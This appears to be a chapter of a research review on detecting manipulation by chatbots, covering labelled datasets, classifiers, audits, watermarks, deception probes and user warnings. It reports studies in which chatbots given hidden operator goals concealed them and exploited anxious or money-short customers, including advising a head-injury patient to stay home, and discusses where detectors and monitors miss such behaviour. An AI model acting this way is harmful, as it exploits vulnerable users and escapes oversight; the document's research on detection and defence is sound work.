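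This reply works for small effects, and for larger ones limited to a few people or an obscure contest. It does not work for the more dramatic fear, because if chatbots had moved whole electorates by ten points, ordinary polls would have shown the shift, even if they could not show its cause. The difficulty of detecting covert influence is also not evidence that any is taking place.

A less comforting explanation for the missing effects is that few companies with popular chatbots may have tried to produce them. There is no reason to expect a chatbot to push millions of people in the same direction if it hasn't been instructed to promote a policy, and rival campaigns that use AI may partly cancel each other out. The lack of a visible swing so far is therefore better evidence of how chatbots have behaved than of what one could do if its operator used it to promote a policy.

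## Detecting manipulation from the text of a conversation

People can't read millions of conversations, so finding manipulation in ordinary use requires software. A detector classifies a message or a whole dialogue as manipulative or not. Some detectors also label the tactic or mark the words that carry it out.

To develop a detector, researchers usually have people label examples, then train or instruct a model to reproduce the labels, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their judge for manipulative cues. The last step is to test the model on new examples, preferably from a different source.

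### How far people agree on the labels

Early work dealt with propaganda in news articles. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) had professional annotators mark every passage in 451 articles that used one of 18 techniques, such as loaded language or flag-waving. They had first tried ordinary readers, who tended not to see propaganda in texts they agreed with. Even the professionals, working alone before comparing notes in pairs, often disagreed on which passages to mark. The two pairs' agreement scores were 0.30 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement, mostly because one person had missed a passage the other noticed. Each pair then settled its differences with a third person.

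The researchers chose only techniques that a reader can recognise without outside information. They left out card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) because an annotator would have to know what the article had omitted. The same criterion excludes paltering, such as the pharmacy chatbot's selective account of the iron trial, because a reader can't detect the omission from the text alone.

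Later projects changed the list of techniques but didn't make the judgement much easier. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) used 14 categories. *ProBel* (2026) uses 23, and its annotators' agreement with the final English labels is about 0.54. The same comparison in 2019 gave values from 0.42 to 0.76. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports agreement of 0.63 for 20 techniques in Indian news, but it uses a different measure and only 46 marked passages.

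In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three students labeled each of 4,000 exchanges from film scripts for manipulation, for 11 techniques such as feigning innocence, and for five vulnerabilities such as low self-esteem. Film characters do not talk like ordinary people, so other studies used more natural material. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used the reality show *Survivor*, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used unscripted web videos. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations between a chatbot and a user.

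| Dataset | Source | Dialogues | Agreement on whether a dialogue is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film scripts | 4,000 | 0.60 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Reality show | 220 | 0.43 |
| Gao and colleagues | Web videos | 5,000 | 0.52 |
| Contro and colleagues | Simulated chatbot conversations | 553 | 0.61 |

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, so all four figures are moderate. People agree less about which tactic was used. In the chatbot conversations, agreement ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for negging, which means making someone feel bad about themselves so that they will comply. Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. De Freitas and colleagues had two raters classify companion apps' replies to a goodbye, with agreement between 0.91 and 1, probably because the situation never varied and the tactics were easy to tell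 apart.

A label records what an annotator thought of a dialogue, not whether the dialogue influenced anyone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that most detection benchmarks are not linked to measured effects on people.

Manipulation is also far more common in the datasets than in ordinary conversation. Because manipulative dialogues are rare, researchers searched for likely cases to label, and annotators labelled about 70% of the film and web-video dialogues manipulative. A detector that classified every one of these dialogues as manipulative would therefore be right about 70% of the time.

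### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns of words go with each label. The simplest kind counts words and applies logistic regression. A stronger kind fine-tunes a small language model on the labelled examples.

A prompted judge is a general language model that is given written instructions and needs no training examples. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, uses a prompt that describes the model as "a manipulation detection expert". The model has to answer yes or no to whether the dialogue contains manipulation, then name the main manipulator, then pick the techniques from a fixed list.

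Early language models used to detect manipulation produced far too many false positives. Of 899 non-manipulative film dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo classified 312 as manipulative and Llama-2-13B classified 879 as manipulative. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to misclassify swearing and general nastiness as manipulation. They also checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged in a search of the film scripts, and only 464, about a third, were manipulative.

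Newer models did not clearly fix this. On the web-video dialogues, GPT-5 Chat was right 70.9% of the time, hardly better than always answering "yes". Its reported precision and recall (the share of manipulative dialogues it found) imply that it flagged about 85% of the harmless ones. Gao and colleagues trained much smaller models on the dataset, adding dialogues and explanations written by a larger model. These smaller models were right 78% to 81% of the time, but the best of them still flagged 23% of harmless dialogues and missed 17% of manipulative ones. The test was also easier than real use because it included only dialogues on which all three annotators agreed.

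Training brought no such advantage on the simulated chatbot conversations. The best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a small trained model both had an F1 score of about 0.6 across the tactics. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Contro and colleagues warn that either detector would produce too many false alarms in real use. Naming tactics on *Survivor* was harder still, and GPT-4o's best F1 score was 0.37. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a classifier intended for a warning system agreed with the known tactics barely more than would be expected by chance.

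### Judges that do not know what to look for

An auditor may not know in advance which tactic a chatbot uses. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how much this matters. They instructed two small models to show one of ten "hidden intentions" whenever a certain topic came up, and to answer normally otherwise. The ten included invented consensus, emotional manipulation and covert product promotion. Because they had planted the behaviour themselves, they knew which replies contained it. They then asked judges about each reply, either describing the intention to look for or asking whether the reply had any hidden intention.

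| Judge | Told what to look for: harmless flagged | Told what to look for: manipulative missed | Not told: harmless flagged | Not told: manipulative missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed half the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four judges, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies. Giving the judges all ten descriptions at once helped only partly.

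Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since a reply written to show one behaviour, or none, can show another by accident. Several of the ten categories, such as insecure code and excessive refusals, would also not count as manipulation under most definitions, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well these models detect manipulation. But the task should have been easier than a real audit, because the planted behaviour was obvious and fitted into a single reply.

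The trained classifiers in this study did badly when a hidden intention appeared with a topic absent from the training data. F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories, apparently because the classifiers had learned to recognize topics rather than intentions.

### Testing chatbots with a hidden goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots given a hidden goal by their operator exploit what customers reveal about themselves, and whether anyone could detect this from the conversation alone. Many judges are given more than the conversation. Yue and colleagues, for instance, had also shown their judge the assistant's private reasoning, which an outsider would not normally see.

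A chatbot that recommends the option its operator prefers might have recommended it without being given that goal. To separate the operator's influence from the model's default choice, Jiang and colleagues first asked each model 20 times to choose between two options, without giving it a goal. They kept the scenario only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed. They then made the other option the operator's goal. In one scenario, an airline customer could take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times, so the goal was to get the customer to take the voucher.

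Each customer message revealed one of four things: that the customer was very anxious, was short of money, did not understand the subject or had nobody to ask. A matching message said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue, and was otherwise identical. The system prompt contained either no goal, a plainly stated goal, a goal the chatbot had to hide, a goal described as company policy, or a goal with 100 points for success. The researchers collected two replies to every combination from 15 models. With 7,745 usable pairings of model and scenario, this gave

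7,745 × 4 situations × 2 versions × 5 prompts × 2 replies = 619,600 replies

Two language models labelled every reply for whether it pushed the customer towards the goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation, meaning that at least one sentence used that situation as a reason or as pressure to accept. Expressing sympathy or explaining costs did not count as exploitation. The models agreed well about pushing (0.85) but less well about exploitation (0.60), as did two people who labelled 300 replies (0.90 and 0.69).

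### What the chatbots did

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, never did so in more than about 2% of replies. The nine open models pushed the goal in 14% of replies when they hadn't been given it, 54% when it was stated plainly, and 69% when they were offered points for success. When told to hide the goal, they pushed it in 26% of replies.

Pushing a goal harder could lead to more exploitation of every customer, vulnerable or not. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared the increases:

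targeting effect = increase in exploitation for vulnerable customers − increase for matched customers

Suppose the goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 22% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 12% for other customers. The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases, 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points.

With a plainly stated goal, the open models showed a measured effect of 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted distress or financial strain. Whether customers had anybody to ask made no difference, and the open models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones, so they were not simply targeting any weakness.

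In the airline scenario, the chatbot wrote "Considering how tight things are right now" and then recommended the voucher, which was worth $270 less. In another scenario, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the goal of keeping a customer with a head injury out of the emergency department. It told her that since she felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to sleep it off at home. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers less when they were short of money, and advised one of them against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Giving a model a sales target therefore does not inevitably lead to this behaviour.

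The customers and companies were invented, and nobody acted on the advice. The study also gave models only goals that conflicted with their own recommendations, so it does not show what they do when the operator prefers the product they would have recommended anyway.

### Detecting the exploitation

In the main test, the researchers measured how well detectors could distinguish exploitation from ordinary salesmanship, using only replies that pushed the goal. Half the replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained the detectors on replies from the open models that had been given a plainly stated goal, then tested them on new scenarios, other kinds of instruction and six commercial models not used in training.

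The best fine-tuned detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. A detector based on word counts was right about 64% of the time. The best prompted judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 62%, and smaller ones were barely better than guessing.

Two prompted language models had produced the labels, so such models can recognise at least some exploitation. Where the two human annotators agreed, the labelling models' joint verdict matched theirs 96% of the time. But those models were told the goal and went through the reply sentence by sentence, and the researchers discarded replies on which the two models disagreed. The low scores therefore show that a single general question works badly. A better prompt might close much of the gap, though an auditor would usually have to guess the goal.

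The 79% figure also somewhat overstates how well the detector would work for the people who most need it. The label "exploitative" also covers replies to the matched customers, such as one that uses a customer's comfortable finances as a reason to spend more, and these were easier to detect. Among replies from open models, the best detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones sent to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% of those sent to matched customers. The researchers suggest that a comforting sentence and an exploitative one often share most of their words.

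### The same words to a different customer

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the label depends on the customer by keeping each reply unchanged and replacing the revealing sentence in the customer's message with its opposite. The two judges then labelled the new pair. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might write, "The monthly plan spreads the cost, so you could start today." This reply uses the customer's situation to hurry her into buying if she has just said that she is short of money, but it is an ordinary description of a payment plan if she has said that money is no issue.

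The researchers measured success by AUROC, which is how often a detector ranks an exploitative example above a harmless one. Kosinski and colleagues used the same measure for their predictions from Facebook Likes. Random guessing would score 50%. A detector given only the reply scored 51% and one given only the message scored 59%, while one given both scored 96%.

The result for the reply alone follows largely from the design. Nearly every reply appeared twice with opposite labels, and a detector given only the reply has to give the same answer both times. The detector's success with the message and reply together is more informative, because it shows that a detector can learn to use the combination well. The artificial pairings may have made this easier, since the judges considered only 14% of the swapped conversations natural. For example, a reply that begins "since money is tight" makes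 little sense to someone who has just said the opposite. However, accuracy was still 94% on the natural ones.

In the main test, adding the message improved accuracy by only about four points, because most replies repeat enough of the customer's situation to reveal it. Context will matter more when a chatbot avoids mentioning the customer's situation, or when the customer revealed it weeks earlier and the auditor has only today's messages.

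### New vulnerabilities and hidden instructions

Exploitation looked similar across subjects and models. Removing one of the 12 subject areas, such as travel or health, from the training data lowered AUROC by only 0.2 points, and removing a family of models lowered it by 1.4. These drops are much smaller than the collapse that Srivastav and colleagues found in unfamiliar contexts, perhaps because these detectors had trained on many subjects and so could not rely on any one of them.

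Unfamiliar vulnerabilities were a bigger problem for the detectors. AUROC fell from 84% to 73% when they were trained on three of the customers' situations and tested on the fourth. The models used different tactics in each situation, mostly offering relief to anxious customers and presenting the cost as a saving or an investment to those short of money. Real customers also reveal bereavements, illnesses and divorces, and no dataset will cover every situation.

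Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect whether pressure on a user came from an operator's goal or from the model itself, which a regulator would need to know before blaming the operator. AUROC was about 94% when the goals were plainly stated. When the chatbot had to hide its goal, AUROC fell to 61% for the open models and 53% for the commercial ones. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies with hidden goals were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on examples with hidden goals raised AUROC for the commercial models to 84%, so the replies contain some trace of the instruction. The detectors still recognised exploitation about as well as before. An auditor could therefore show that a reply took advantage of a customer without being able to show who was responsible.

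### Why most alarms would be false

Tests with equal numbers of manipulative and harmless replies are a poor guide to how often a detector's alarms would be correct in practice. Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 replies, of which 1% are manipulative, and it catches 79% of the manipulative replies and correctly passes 79% of the harmless ones. These rates are assumed for illustration, since the 79% in the hidden-goal study is an overall accuracy on a balanced test. The detector would flag 79 manipulative replies and 2,079 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

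- Of the 100 manipulative replies, the detector flags 79 and misses 21.
- Of the 9,900 harmless replies, it wrongly flags 21%, or 2,079.

The detector raises 2,158 alarms, and 79 of them are correct, a precision of 3.7%. In general,

precision = (share caught × base rate) ÷ (share caught × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of all replies that are manipulative. In the balanced test the same detector would have had a precision of 79%. AUROC gives no warning of this, because it stays the same whatever the base rate.

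| Detector | Base rate | Correct alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 79% detector | 10% | 790 | 1,890 | 29% |
| Assumed 79% detector | 1% | 79 | 2,079 | 3.7% |
| Assumed 79% detector | 0.1% | 8 | 2,098 | 0.4% |
| Hidden-goal detector, stricter threshold | 1% | 67 | about 350 | 16% |
| Scam detector | 1% | 98 | 264 | 27% |

The fourth row uses results from a more realistic test by Jiang and colleagues, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes. A detector that read both the message and the reply caught 67% of these pushes with a precision of 65%, so it must have flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If that false-alarm rate held at a base rate of 1%, about one alarm in six would be correct, which is far better than one in 27 but still means that most alarms would be false.

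The last row comes from *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), whose detector missed 2 of 128 scam conversations and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless ones. If 1% of conversations were scams, nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false, even though scams are easier to detect than manipulation in general. Because the test included so few harmless conversations, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6.7%.

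The rarer manipulation is, the lower a detector's false alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 48% of the interactions it stops are attacks (its precision). If attacks were ten times rarer, it would have to make a tenth as many false interruptions to keep that precision. The paper also suggests checking only important decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions. A pharmacy could check the replies just before a customer pays.

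The precision a detector needs depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. A short note asking a customer to take another look does little harm if it is wrong, though people will ignore such notes if they see too many. An accusation against a company needs much stronger evidence.

A detector that is unreliable about single replies can still help compare chatbots. The assumed 79% detector would flag 2,158 of 10,000 replies from a chatbot that manipulates 1% of the time, and 2,680 of 10,000 from one that manipulates 10% of the time. That difference is far too large to be chance, although nobody could tell which flags were correct. The comparison assumes that the detector has the same error rates for both chatbots, which may not hold. For example, a lender's chatbot will meet more customers who are short of money than a bookshop's will, and the hidden-goal detectors made more mistakes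 in conversations with such customers.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, assume manipulation can be detected, which is not yet possible. This is true if the bans are enforced by scanning replies. But even a perfect detector would not be enough to decide a case under Article 5 of the Act, because the text of a reply rarely shows whether it distorted the person's decision or was likely to cause significant harm.

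## Detection by audits, account data, model internals and people's own judgement

Auditors can compare many replies to find out what a chatbot would have told a different customer, or what it told the same customer last month, because a single reply doesn't show this. Platforms can also compare accounts, developers can look inside the model, and users can sometimes tell that something is wrong.

### Putting the same question to a chatbot

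An audit tests whether a chatbot's answers depend on something they should not. Suppose an auditor asks a pharmacy's chatbot "I'm always tired. Should I take iron?" four times in May and four times in June, and scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it promotes the supplement. The May replies score 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the June replies score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average has risen from 4 to 7, but a chatbot's wording is partly random, so the auditor needs to know how likely a gap this large would be by chance.

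A permutation test checks this by shuffling the replies between the months. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only two of them, the actual division and the same division with the months swapped, put the averages at least 3 points apart. If nothing had changed, the chance of so large a gap would be 2 ÷ 70, or about 3%. The same test can compare replies to different types of user, such as an anxious and a calm customer, instead of replies from May and June.

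Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used a permutation test to detect changes to a system prompt. They asked models general questions about politics or religion under a neutral prompt, and again under a prompt that added, for example, belief in a conspiracy theory. They turned each reply into an embedding, rather than scoring it, and measured how similar the average embeddings of the two batches were. They then shuffled the replies to each question between the batches to see how often the averages differed at least as much by chance.

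Across all experiments, the test correctly flagged 444 of 454 altered prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unaltered ones. It worked even when the prompt told the model not to mention the conspiracy theory and none of the questions were about the theory.

Continuous monitoring would produce more false alarms. Kröger and Barkett counted a result as a detection if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. An auditor who ran one such test a day on an unchanged chatbot would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more small changes. Even correcting a typing error in the system prompt can trigger a detection, so someone still has to read the replies to find out whether a change matters. The method would also miss a chatbot that had pushed supplements since its first day, because the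 auditor would have no neutral replies to compare with.

### A month of daily questions

Commercial chatbots change without notice. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five versions of Mistral, Gemini and Claude the same questions twice a day for 30 days, through the chat pages that consumers use. The chatbots scored 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and also rated 15 hypothetical reforms.

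Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Against this normal variation, Vasilyev found three changes in the services. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, its chatbot's scores shifted towards zero, its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and its comments became about three times as long. The main visible sign of the move was a renamed option. For six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and rated the reforms as less beneficial. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out, then went back to normal. Vasilyev could not find out why, and the change was visible only in the judgements themselves.

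None of this looks like manipulation, since most of the changes made the chatbots more cautious. The results show that an audit can detect a change without revealing its cause. The audit itself can also introduce differences. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day, probably because Vasilyev put the questions in a new order each day. An auditor who rewords or reorders questions between visits could mistake the resulting differences for a change in the chatbot.

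News can also change the right answer. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 election questions almost daily for about four months. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) reuses their data and says they built the question set from 573 basic questions and 22 variations. Some questions, such as how elections guard against fraud, should get the same answer every day, while answers about the candidates should change with events. If both kinds of answer shift overnight, the model has probably changed, but if only the answers about candidates shift, the news may be the reason.

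### Varying the user

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that outside audits could catch covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. In their eight-week experiment, basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations with the persuading chatbot. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing the topic at least once (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). But the chatbot argued against each person's view, so it promoted basic income to opponents and criticised it to supporters. An auditor who averaged over all users might have concluded that the chatbot was balanced.

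*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning political views to scripted users. In each of 7,500 conversations with six models, the user chatted about a topic, revealed a view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted refusals separately instead of treating them as moderate answers.

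| Model | Abortion answers refused | Average position, by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | From 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | From 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

If refusals had been scored as 5, every model except GPT-5.5 would have looked roughly neutral. Counting refusals separately shows that Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. When Grok gave an answer, it leaned conservative. Every model moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their refusals to take a position on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, most models kept the same position whatever the user believed.

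Agreeing with users can reinforce a false belief, but it is not the same as manipulating them. The audit is more useful for showing what a comparison across users can reveal. Timoneda found that the newer of two Grok releases stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives. A bias score based on average positions would have missed this change.

Timoneda queried the commercial models through their APIs, so the results may not hold for the consumer apps, which can have different system prompts. The positions of models that refused most questions are also based on few answers.

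Audits also go out of date quickly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistently they treated paired political prompts. Average scores were 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5, so a good result for one release was a poor guide to the next. An operator who recognised the auditor could also behave well only during the audit. Auditors therefore need accounts and questions that resemble ordinary use, and should keep some of them secret.

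### Watermarks and detectors of AI-written text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text so that software can later recognise it. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the system uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word. The model then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

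Human writers don't use the key, so about half their words will be green. In 200 words, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than 5 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

Short messages are much harder to identify. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment had a median length of 54 words. If the same 70% of those words were green, that would be 38 words instead of the 27 expected by chance. About one in 500 human-written texts of this length would score as high, so a platform that scanned a million of them would wrongly flag about 2,000.

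A watermark also works only if the developer adds it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, but someone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. Rewriting a text weakens its watermark.

Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look for features that are more common in AI-written text, such as highly predictable wording, or are trained to tell the difference using examples of human and AI writing. The two kinds of writing overlap, so a detector may flag a person who writes plain, conventional prose and miss text from a model with an unusual style. Detectors also have to be updated as new models appear, and they have to handle AI-written text that people have edited.

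Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably detect manipulation. It would flag both the pharmacy chatbot's suggestion of a blood test and its remark about the customer's children, but it would not flag the same remark from a human assistant. Knowing the origin of a text helps mainly when someone has lied about it, as the University of Zurich's researchers did when they used software to post on Reddit as a trauma counsellor. Proof that a machine wrote that comment would also prove that the claimed experience was false.

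### Accounts acting together

Influence operations often use many accounts to make a view look more popular than it is. Platforms look for these operations by comparing what accounts do as well as what they write. Suppose people share 1,000 different news links in a day, and two unrelated accounts each share 10 of them at random. On average, the two accounts would have 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 links in common. If two accounts that each shared 10 links have six in common, they are probably not acting independently.

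The calculation is too simple for real accounts, because some links are far more popular than others and supporters of the same party read the same websites. Investigators therefore need to compare suspicious accounts with genuine supporters and look for several coincidences at once, such as accounts registering on the same day, posting in the same order or connecting from the same device.

Language models make it less useful to compare the wording of posts across accounts, because a model can word the same argument differently for each one. An operator used to need many writers to do this. Similar timing and shared devices may still connect the accounts. Only the platform can see most of this information, but the model's developer may notice that one customer is writing for many accounts. Anthropic reported such a case in 2025, involving a service with more than 100 fake accounts.

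Neither coordination nor AI authorship proves manipulation. Volunteers for a charity may all post the same petition within an hour, openly and honestly. Comparing accounts also can't detect a company's chatbot manipulating customers in private conversations, because no fake accounts are involved.

### Probes that flag deception or persuasion

A developer can also look for signs of manipulation in the model's activations. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used a probe to detect deception this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. They still considered probes too weak to be a robust defence. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were deceptive, only about half of the replies such a probe flagged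 would actually be deceptive.

A probe trained on false statements may miss paltering, which is misleading someone without lying, as the pharmacy chatbot did with its selective account of the iron trial. A probe for persuasion may also react to honest arguments.

Jaipersaud and colleagues expect their persuasion probes to be most useful when run on a model while it is talking to someone. An outsider could instead run a separate model on the finished conversation, as the researchers did in their experiments, but that model has only the text, so it can't reveal a hidden goal that left no trace there. The activations of the model that wrote the reply might reveal such a goal.

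Developers have access to those activations, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. A pharmacy that rents a commercial model receives only the model's replies, as do customers, journalists and most academics. A regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

People who can read a chatbot's activations can often read its system prompt too, so they don't need a probe to find a written instruction to exploit guilt. Probes are therefore most useful when a model has learned to manipulate during training and no written instruction reveals it.

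### Whether people notice

People who talk to a chatbot usually know that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98–99% of participants recognised this even when nobody had told them. The Zurich experiment suggested that AI is much harder to recognise on a forum, where people expect to meet other people.

Recognising an AI is also easier than recognising what it is trying to do. The hidden campaign in the eight-week experiment made users only slightly more suspicious, and participants in the contests with human persuaders could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

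### "AI-generated" labels

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether telling them makes them harder to persuade. Just before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and banner. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

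| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. They learned little new from it, and 30% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one. Learning the instructions halved the effect. Participants who learned them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but did not leave early. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

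Labels did not help with written messages either, where the author was harder to guess. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written text about a policy, labelled as the work of an expert AI or a human expert, or left unlabelled. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the texts moved support by almost 10 points on average, and that the labels had no significant effect on this shift. About 92% of participants believed the label, so they evidently found an argument about as convincing from a machine as from a person. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

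### A warning before the conversation

A warning about persuasion seems to work better than a label about authorship, even if the warning contains no information about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. They tested it in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. The chatbot usually argued against the person's initial view.

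Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the housing chatbot had not moved people far. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people specifically against political persuasion. The evidence does not establish this, because the experiments did not test whether warned participants would still accept good advice from an honest chatbot. Every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and people who saw it every day might soon ignore it.

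### When distrust blocks accurate information

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how distrust can do harm. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of the message also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct each participant's belief.

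Among people who received no message about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who received the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who abandoned the belief completely was 34% in the first group and 22% in the second. People who received the strongest message also wrote more and argued more, much as people in the British experiment did after learning the chatbot's instructions.

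A politician who wanted voters to ignore accurate corrections could therefore benefit from calling chatbots biased. A warning should be judged by whether it makes people more resistant to manipulation than to honest persuasion. None of these experiments tested this, which would require giving the same warning to people talking to a manipulative chatbot and to people talking to an honest one.

### Showing people the tactics as they happen

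*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a more specific warning, an interface called DISARM that points out a chatbot's tactics during the conversation. The researchers had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

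Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The general warnings achieved a smaller reduction, but they were tested with different chatbots and topics. The interface combined a warning, tags, explanations and a summary, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

People who saw the tags confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often, they disputed its reasoning or said that its advice did not suit them. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance. People who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, though they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

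Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan that named the tactic and the hidden aim it would use, if any. The interface took its tags from that plan and did not detect the tactics by itself. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would have no reason to share such a plan, and a dishonest system could provide a false one.

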